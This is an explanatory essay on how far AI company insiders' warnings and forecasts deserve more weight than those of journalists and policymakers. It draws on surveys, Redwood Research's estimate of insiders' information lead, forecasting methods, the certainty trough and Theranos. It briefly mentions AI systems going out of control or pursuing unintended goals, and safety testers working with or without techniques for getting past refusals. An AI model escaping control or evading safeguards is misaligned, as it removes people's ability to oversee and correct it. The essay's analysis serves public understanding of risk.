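# Do technical insiders judge a technology better than journalists and policymakers, and how much weight do their warnings deserve?

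## Who counts as an insider, and what are they being asked to judge?

People who work at the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that the technology could do enormous harm, and even cause human extinction. Many people who use those companies' products see little sign of such danger in them. Outsiders therefore have to decide how much weight to give insiders' warnings, as earlier generations did with other technologies.

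Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column illustrates the dispute with two people. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to tidy up emails, and doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, watches AI systems improve all day and spends the evenings discussing whether they will cure cancer or go out of control. The column appeared the week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about the leading AI companies.

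The columnists cite no poll for this picture, and polls suggest that the unworried manager is less typical. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week, and that 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. Heavy use doesn't seem to calm people either. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, as Gault reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). The public is worried too, but a user who worries about a job and an employee who worries about extinction differ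 partly in what they have seen and partly in which question they are answering.

### Access and expertise

A person can have non-public access to a technology without understanding it, although the word "insider" tends to suggest both. Here, an insider is someone who has that access through building, testing or managing the technology. An outside expert has the technical training but not the access, such as a professor of machine learning who works only with published models.

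Many insiders are not experts. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked US adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The 1,334 employees who answered came from every department, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. An accountant at such a company may use an unreleased model every day and know no better than a journalist why it behaves as it does. Some insiders don't work for the company. An independent tester who gets early access to a model is an insider for that model only, and only while the access lasts.

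Even the people with the most access have limited information. The Axios columnists estimate that insiders see finished models some weeks before the public, and early training data on future models months before. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* adds that employees see private information only from their own company and must wait like everyone else for news of competitors, though good gossip shortens the wait. An employee who predicts what "the labs" will have built by next year is therefore an insider at one of them and a well-connected outsider to the rest. After someone resigns, their inside knowledge quickly goes out of date because the field moves fast.

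Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers choose for their measured record of accurate short-term predictions, and they may have neither the access nor the training. Journalists and policymakers usually lack all three. Journalists have sources and policymakers have legal powers, but both spend much of their working lives deciding whom to believe.

Survey findings about what experts think of AI depend a good deal on whom the pollster counts as an expert. In Pew Research Center surveys, AI experts were far more optimistic than the public, as Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Insiders' warnings give the opposite impression, that those who know AI best fear it most. The surveyed experts and the insiders who issue warnings may really disagree, but much of the apparent conflict has other explanations. AI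 experts at large are a wider group than the staff of a few leading companies, and a person can expect great benefits from AI while also giving a 10% chance to catastrophe.

### Four questions in one dispute

Arguments about a technology tend to mix four questions: what it does now, what it will do next, how fast people will adopt it and what effects that will have, and how dangerous it is and what anyone should do about the danger.

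Insiders and the public are closer in their views of what AI can do now than the Axios sketch suggests. Sacher and colleagues listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any business would use it. The two groups gave similar answers about the present. They differed more over how much AI helps. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may be reporting accurately, since they do different work and the staff have had more practice.

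Anyone with access to a model can check a claim about its present abilities by running it, though casual use is a poor test. In the experiments behind *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they concluded too much when it failed at tasks that are easy for people or succeeded at difficult ones. A manager could therefore dismiss a capable system after one silly answer, and an employee could overrate a model after watching it solve a problem that defeated the whole team.

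Opinions differ more about what AI will do next. 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Seeing unreleased models gives insiders real evidence for these forecasts, but they still have to extrapolate from it.

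Adoption is a separate matter from capability, or what a technology can do. According to Fortune (2026), adoption often runs slower than many in the tech industry predict, and a capability that nobody uses has very little economic effect. Even businesses have trouble predicting their own adoption. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares firms' forecasts of their AI use with their actual use, based on US Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their forecasts. The effects of adoption are no easier to predict. Lobentanzer (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that expected productivity gains differed systematically from actual results.

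Insiders' economic forecasts may owe little to special knowledge of the economy. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model to estimate the growth they implied for the United States in 2030. The median was 17.1% for AI company staff and 5.4% for the public, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap, according to the Korean summary. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff appear to reason about the labour market much as the public does, but from different beliefs about AI. Working at an AI company also gives them no special insight into how a hospital or a payroll department will respond to the product.

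"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, is about the danger of AI and what to do about it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. The signatories are about the best sources an outsider could have on how close the companies are, but their jobs give them no particular advantage in judging whether Washington could build such tools or whether other countries would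 go along with a slowdown.

Someone who is good at judging what a system does today may not be good at judging its dangers, partly because people mostly improve at judgements when they can find out they were wrong. An engineer can discover a mistake about a model's present abilities the same afternoon. A prediction about the next model takes months to check, one about the economy takes years, and nobody would be left to learn from a correct prediction of extinction.

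Another reason is that a forecast of disaster has several parts. Suppose a disaster happens only if a dangerous capability arrives, someone gives the system enough reach to use it, and the safeguards then fail. The chance of disaster is the product of the three chances, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. An outsider who puts them at 50%, 50% and 10% (the numbers here are invented) gets 2.5%. An insider who has seen the capability can raise the first number to 100%, but this raises the total only to 5%. An insider who tests safeguards, and has learned nothing new about the capability but has found that the safeguards fail half the time, gets 12.5%. So some technical knowledge does bear heavily on danger, but it depends on which step the knowledge is about.

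Deciding what should be done is also partly a question of values. In Anthropic's survey of the public, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. Nobody can learn how much risk those cures are worth by spending time with an unreleased model.

### Scoring forecasts and weighing warnings

Comparing insiders with anyone else requires a measure of how good a forecaster is. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the predicted events happen. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. But calibration alone isn't enough. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

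Forecasters also get a better Brier score if they can tell the wet days from the dry ones. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Analysts average the scores over many forecasts.

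The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 10% and says 10% expects a score of 0.09. Someone who believes 10% and says 50%, to get attention, expects 0.25.

Scoring forecasts works only when there are many outcomes to score, which the gravest warnings don't provide. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, whose field is getting AI systems to do what people intend, has put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios. If one person says 10%, another says 1%, and the decade passes safely, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, but that single result is very little evidence of who had the better judgement. Survey results need care for a different reason. The 91% of Anthropic's staff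 who expect a Nobel-level discovery don't necessarily think it is 91% likely. They could all reasonably have answered yes if each thought it 55% likely.

Where there is no track record to score, an outsider can sensibly start with the base rate, which here means how often similar warnings have been right. But that rate depends on which warnings count as similar. An employee's letter about AI catastrophe belongs with other warnings by employees and also with other predictions of the end of the world, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from both.

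Bayes' rule says how far to move from that starting point when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

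new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and then one of its builders issues a warning. The outsider estimates that a builder would warn about 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. The warning therefore triples the odds of danger from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%.

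Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such systems, 10 are dangerous. Builders warn of danger in 6 of those and in 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so 6 of the 24 warnings are right. A warning should therefore raise an outsider's estimate of danger from 10% to 25%, which means the warning is still probably mistaken. If builders also warned about 60% of the harmless systems, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the outsider should stay at 10% however sincere the warning was.

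## What can insiders, journalists and policymakers each see?

How much an outsider should learn from a builder's warning depends partly on what builders can see that other people can't. The one attempt to quantify this is *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published in 2026 by Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. They imagined an outside researcher choosing between a crystal ball that shows everything the researcher will know n months from now and a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that comes with it. Seeing ten years ahead would be worth more than the job, while seeing only a few days ahead would be worth less. The insider's advantage is the value of n at which the two are equally useful to a person who wants AI to go well.

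Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and drafted the post, puts n at 2.5 months.

### The insider's head start

Shlegeris thinks employees have the biggest advantage over outsiders on safety. They know how their company trains its models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how colleagues fix it. Outsiders know very little, for instance, about how the leading companies shape a model's character. Employees can also see how their managers react to bad news about a model, which isn't exactly secret but is hard to judge from outside.

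He thinks seeing powerful models early matters less, though it used to give employees a long lead. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. During those periods, its staff had evidence about the near future of AI that outside experts could not have got by thinking harder. Since then, competition has pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Even when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, it published the model's test results about a month after staff began using it.

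Shlegeris ranks technical secrets last, though he gives examples that would have helped outsiders, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published them. These formulas show how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data, and they help to predict how good the next model will be. But he doubts that the big companies are hiding many important methods, because models that anyone can download aren't far behind the closed ones, even though their makers have less computing power. He admits that this comparison is a bit flattering to the downloadable models, since many of them probably learned from the outputs of the closed ones.

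The 2.5 months is Shlegeris's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar, but he would like somebody to do a proper survey. The figure also averages over very different kinds of information. An employee may learn little of importance for most of a year and then hear about something like o1. Companies also keep some projects secret from their own staff. Shlegeris reckons that a technical employee is more than halfway between him and the chief executive in how much they know.

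Insiders can miss developments that their access doesn't help them foresee. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it. They had full access to the model, but its popularity depended on the public. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 turned out much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies, who had no more access to it than journalists did.

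Inside information doesn't always change people's minds about danger. Some employees told Shlegeris that what they learned at work had moderately changed their view of the risk that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. Others said it had made no great difference. If the second group is typical, employees and outside experts who disagree about that risk probably do so for reasons other than access to inside information.

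### Why the gap could grow

A company that pulled well ahead of its rivals, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research, would be under less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for internal use. Shlegeris expects that gossip would mostly stop too, and that companies will sell more finished products that reveal little about the underlying models. More would also happen each month, so the same delay would leave outsiders further behind.

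There are some early signs of this. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's record of how well its models predict text. AI companies normally keep such records private. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the strongest one on sale. The August model was already more than three months old, so on this point an employee was more than 2.5 months ahead. However, a company may never intend to sell some of its internal models, and anyone who reads the charts now knows that these three exist.

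Nobody has repeated Redwood's exercise for a reporter or a legislator. Their gap must be wider than Shlegeris's, since he is unusually well placed. He talks to company staff all the time, some of whom let slip things they shouldn't, and he has the training to understand what he hears. A full-time AI reporter may have sources as good as his, and sees published material almost at once. For example, 机器之心 published a long article about Kaplan's charts within hours. Such a reporter is more likely to fall behind in judging which of twenty new claims matters.

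Legislators lose far more time to inattention than to secrecy. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive and many others had been giving its columnists warnings like Jacob Coxon's for years. Members of Congress called for new rules in large numbers only after Coxon's resignation made the news, though the main claim had been public all along. For a senator whose picture of AI is already a year out of date, another two and a half months of secrecy matter less than that existing delay. But a senator who takes an interest can ask for a briefing and expect to get one.

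### Guessing from outside

When companies publish nothing, outsiders have to estimate, and their estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. An important example is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

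Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In the discussion below *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he promptly cut this to about 25,000. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. His original method was reasonable, and relied partly on what the company would need to charge to make its usual margin. But several quite different combinations of model size, chip efficiency and training method fit the same prices, and only people inside the company knew which was right.

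The error matters because governments have used computation to decide which models to regulate. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A legislator who relied on public estimates would have thought the higher threshold covered more models than it did.

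McCandlish has to guess about other companies much as Nesov does. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, but it has no access to their training data.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Redwood's measure counts information, which an employee could in principle pass on. Insiders also have tacit knowledge, which they haven't put into words and perhaps can't. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could write instructions that would teach a child to ride one. *Learning to build the bomb*, an article in Physics Today, distinguishes tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send to somebody else in a document. The article uses definitions by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie.

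In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi examine the role of tacit knowledge in building nuclear weapons. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Even with these documents, some of Europe's best physicists and top priority from Stalin, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Producing the plutonium in a country ruined by war caused much of the delay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing skills. Britain faced fewer such obstacles, and several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb, but its copy also took longer and came out significantly different.

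Decades later, American weapons designers used computer programs of up to a million lines. They insisted in interviews that the programs didn't replace human judgement, and no more than a few dozen people in the country had the full experience.

An AI researcher who has trained many models probably has some knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as a sense of when a good test result is a fluke. Outsiders therefore have a reason to take a researcher's unease seriously even when the researcher can't fully explain it. But they can't tell whether the unease comes from such knowledge or is only a hunch.

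Practical skill is also narrow. At the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the physicists thought that getting enough plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard and turning it into a bomb would be easy. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too simple a job. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The physicists understood the physics as well as anyone alive, but none of them had done this kind of engineering before.

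### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people most certain about a piece of technical knowledge are those slightly removed from it, rather than the people who produce it. The producers are fairly uncertain because they remember the awkward results and the assumptions behind the final number. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology and use the number but had no part in producing it. It is highest among people further away, who distrust the whole enterprise or favour a rival technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of the knowledge, the trough is the dip in the middle, where the committed users are.

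MacKenzie's main evidence was the history of American nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which drew on interviews with people who designed the guidance systems. Nobody had fired one of these missiles from its silo at a target in the Soviet Union. Engineers inferred its accuracy from test flights along other routes, and they knew how much they were assuming. Officials whose plans depended on the missiles tended to treat the published accuracy as a fact. The fiercest doubters had other commitments. Barry Goldwater, for example, made missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign and wanted the country to rely more on bombers.

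People used the same uncertainty to argue for bombers, larger warheads, cancelling the MX missile and a more dovish defence policy, as Loukissas (2006) notes in *Reading Response*. This raises a problem with the graph, which a university reading group set out in *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). The horizontal axis is supposed to measure distance from the engineers, and a single axis can't also show politics, which contributed to Goldwater's doubts at least as much as distance did.

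MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic drawing without units, so it doesn't show how much more doubtful a producer is than a user. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed scientists who build computer models of the climate, along with atmospheric scientists who work with them, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than the users to spot a model's shortcomings. Lahsen also found it hard to tell producers from users, because people at many sites had each built part of the same model.

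AI companies have the same difficulty. An employee who helps train a model for one narrow skill is a producer of that skill, but only a user of everything else the model does, though one with privileged access. MacKenzie would expect the rest of the staff, investors and enthusiastic customers to be too sure, because they are committed users. It is therefore sensible to ask insiders which part of the work they did.

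The trough suggests that the keenest believers will be too confident that a technology works. That overconfidence could make them either too relaxed or too frightened about its dangers. For missiles, it may make them too relaxed. Many AI warnings, however, start from the belief that the technology will work extremely well, so somebody in the trough could be too frightened because they overrate what the next model can do.

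### News that starts with the industry

Journalists could correct for all this if they had independent sources, but the industry often supplies both the news and the people who comment on it. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and industry was the largest group of sources. The articles often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI's value. They presented AI as a solution to everything from publishing local news to delivering coffee faster, and rarely asked how well it would work or whether something else would work better, according to *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry when reporting on artificial intelligence*.

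The count is eight years old and predates ChatGPT. News about AI is much more negative now, and Axios describes companies panicking over horror stories in the mainstream media. But a frightening story can rely on the industry as heavily as a flattering one. When an employee's warning makes the front page, the claim still comes from inside a company, and most reporters who repeat it can't check it.

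Health research shows more clearly how a claim changes on its way to the public, because the news can be compared with a published paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of statement that went beyond the original paper: advice to readers, claims of causation when the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells.

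| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, when the press release had it | News stories with it, when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that readers blame on journalists was already in the universities' press releases. Scientists approve these releases, as Sumner and colleagues note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), so the people who knew the research best had let the exaggeration through. Journalists also added some of their own. For claims about cause and effect, the figures imply that roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release, and that in the rest the exaggeration first appeared in the news.

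The link is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. An exciting topic might lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, in which case a more sober press release would help less than the table suggests. Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get into the news, which weakens the excuse that hype is needed to get coverage. The year after the findings came out, overstated causal claims in press releases were down from 28% to 13%, according to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. That drop could be due to chance or some other cause, and the drop in the news was too small to be sure of. The link between overstatement in press releases and in the news remained strong.

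Ten newspaper stories about a technology, all based on one company announcement, provide about as much evidence as the announcement itself. A reader who treats them as ten separate opinions will be much too sure.

### What outsiders do better

Outsiders can compare several companies, while employees know only their own from the inside. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, so anyone can compare models across companies and years. Anthropic finds such scores useful, and Kaplan discusses them alongside his company's private data. Epoch AI also compares spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly, about threefold a year. Most engineers at either company could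 not have learned this from their own work.

Outsiders can also check a company's claims without caring whether the company likes the answer, and they can listen to employees whom management would rather ignore. The blood-testing company Theranos is an example of both. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Its board included two former US secretaries of state, and magazines published admiring profiles that relied heavily on what Holmes told them.

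John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, started with a tip from a pathologist and blogger who didn't believe Theranos's claims. He found former employees who had seen the machines fail, and doctors whose patients had received strange results. He had his own blood tested by Theranos and by an ordinary laboratory. In October 2015 he reported that the company ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device and most of the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, had complained to the federal regulator, whose inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

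The people at Theranos fit MacKenzie's curve rather well. Laboratory staff knew how unreliable the machines were, while the directors, who were entitled to ask but had little training in the subject, were sure that they worked. George Shultz, one of the former secretaries of state on the board, heard about the problems from his own grandson, who had worked there, but believed the company instead. The journalist knew less about the machines than any technician there, but he was useful because he could gather what several technicians, doctors and patients knew and check it against results from a rival laboratory.

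A case like this is famous because the truth came out, so it can't show how often outsiders succeed. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales came closer to an answer in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. They credited employees with 17% of the detections, and the media and regulators of particular industries, such as energy or health care, with 13% each. Auditors, who examine companies' accounts, had 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of the US stock market, had 7%.

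Employees exposed more of these frauds than journalists did, but the gap is much smaller than their access would suggest. In most of these companies, somebody on the staff must have known about the fraud before any reporter did. Many kept quiet, largely because of money and loyalty. The figures cover only frauds that came to light, and the credit for exposing them is hard to divide. Carreyrou, for example, could not have written his story without the employees, whose complaints to management had achieved nothing.

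Fraud is easier to expose than a danger that hasn't happened yet. A reporter could check a company's blood test against another laboratory's test of the same person in the same week. A reporter can't check the claim that a future AI system will escape control in this way, but can still find out whether other employees believe it and what the company's own tests found.

### What government testers see

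Governments can ask for access that no newspaper would get. Specialist testers for the British and American governments now receive some leading AI models before the public does. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards.

What outside testers find depends heavily on the version of the model they receive. A model with its normal safeguards may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about the ability. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, a critical commentary also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from the company's wording that Britain's testers had been given only shallow access, without the internal techniques for getting past refusals. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn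 its safety filters down or off. The commentary warned that users, who have far more time than any tester, would later discover what the testers had missed.

Even testers with deeper access to a finished model miss most of what employees see. A tester who receives a model some weeks before release hasn't watched it develop, and doesn't necessarily hear about models that the company keeps for its own use. California's law SB 53 begins to address the second problem. It requires companies to report to the state's emergency services office every three months on the risks from models they use internally, as Shlegeris notes, though the companies write those reports themselves.

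Anthropic has proposed going further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published figures on how much of its research AI now performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also said it plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would be able to check the published figures against the company's systems, which journalists and senators can't do. If other companies did the same, an organisation with evaluators inside several of them could compare their unreleased models, something even the companies' chief executives can't do.

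## When does technical knowledge make forecasts more accurate?

An evaluator inside an AI company may be no better than a journalist at predicting what happens next. Psychologists have studied expert judgement for decades, mostly in other professions, and have found it very good in some studies and very poor in others.

Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, ran experiments in which confident people judged badly, and he had once been one of those people himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. His confidence persisted even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

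In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree, concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. By taking them through particular cases, researchers found that the nurses were using a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock traders lack the regularity, because if public information reliably showed which share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

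A regular environment can still involve plenty of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but the odds are the same every night, so players can learn them. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor often correctly predicted which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

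### One engineer and two forecasts

Suppose a battery engineer has tested hundreds of cells and usually learned the results within days. Cells that are going to fail tend to show similar early signs. If the engineer looks at a new prototype and says it won't last the winter, a manager should listen, even if the engineer's reasons are vague.

Suppose somebody asks the same engineer what share of new cars will be electric in ten years. The answer depends on oil prices, taxes, rival manufacturers and several elections. An engineer who made one such forecast every year from the age of 25 would see the first result at 35 and have only eleven by 45, as many as a prototype tester can get in a fortnight. All eleven would come from one industry over overlapping decades.

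Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise." Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman worried that good feedback on short-term tasks would make professionals too confident about long-term ones. Klein was less worried about engineers and weather forecasters, who in his experience usually refuse to judge matters outside their field. Even if most engineers refuse to give a ten-year forecast, though, a reporter who wants one can keep asking until an engineer agrees.

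A forecaster's confidence doesn't show whether a forecast comes from skill, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel much the same to the person who has them. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by how predictable the subject is and how much practice the person has had at predicting it. By this test, an AI researcher's unexplained unease is more likely to reflect tacit knowledge if it concerns something the researcher has often seen go wrong.

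### The inside view and the outside view

People usually forecast their own projects from the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the problems still to solve. Psychologists call this the inside view. Forecasters who take the outside view ignore most of those details and start from a base rate, such as how long similar projects took or how often they failed. Technical knowledge mostly adds to the inside view.

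Kahneman's own example, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), is a school textbook that he and some colleagues were writing. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish. The answers were all close to two years, but the book took eight. After collecting the estimates, he asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The specialist had already known this when writing down an estimate of about two years.

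Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go roughly to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 37 psychology students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

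Part of the reason is that small risks of delay compound. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Somebody who checks the steps one at a time will miss this, because each step is likely to finish on time. People also leave out delays they haven't thought of.

The outside view can fail too, because it relies on past cases that work the same way as the new one. Processor speeds rose for decades, and anybody who extended the trend in 2003 would have predicted far faster chips by 2010. Engineers who understood how much heat the chips gave off had good reason to expect the rise to stop, which it did in about 2004. The inside view does best when people understand the mechanism well and there are few precedents. A new technology may have few precedents and a poorly understood mechanism, in which case neither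 view works well.

### Political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Each question had a fixed set of possible answers, such as that a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same by a certain date, so he knew how often random guesses would be right. The experts answered questions about the countries they specialised in as well as others.

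The specialists did barely better than experts from other fields. Kahneman and Klein concluded from the results that long-term political forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. Tetlock's data don't support so strong a conclusion. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that "long-term" in Tetlock's book usually meant three to five years, since few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the study.

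Tetlock found that some knowledge of world affairs made forecasts more accurate, but specialising in a country added little. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than nearly all the forecasters.

Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997, and some covered the next 25 years. A weapons programme takes years and needs particular materials and skills, which a specialist can follow, whereas borders may change because a government suddenly collapses.

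### Technologies with a trend

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or better. The successes included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers. The failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

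Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also made a second list of less likely innovations, to which they gave even odds "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave the items on the main list probabilities above 83%. If so, they were extremely overconfident.

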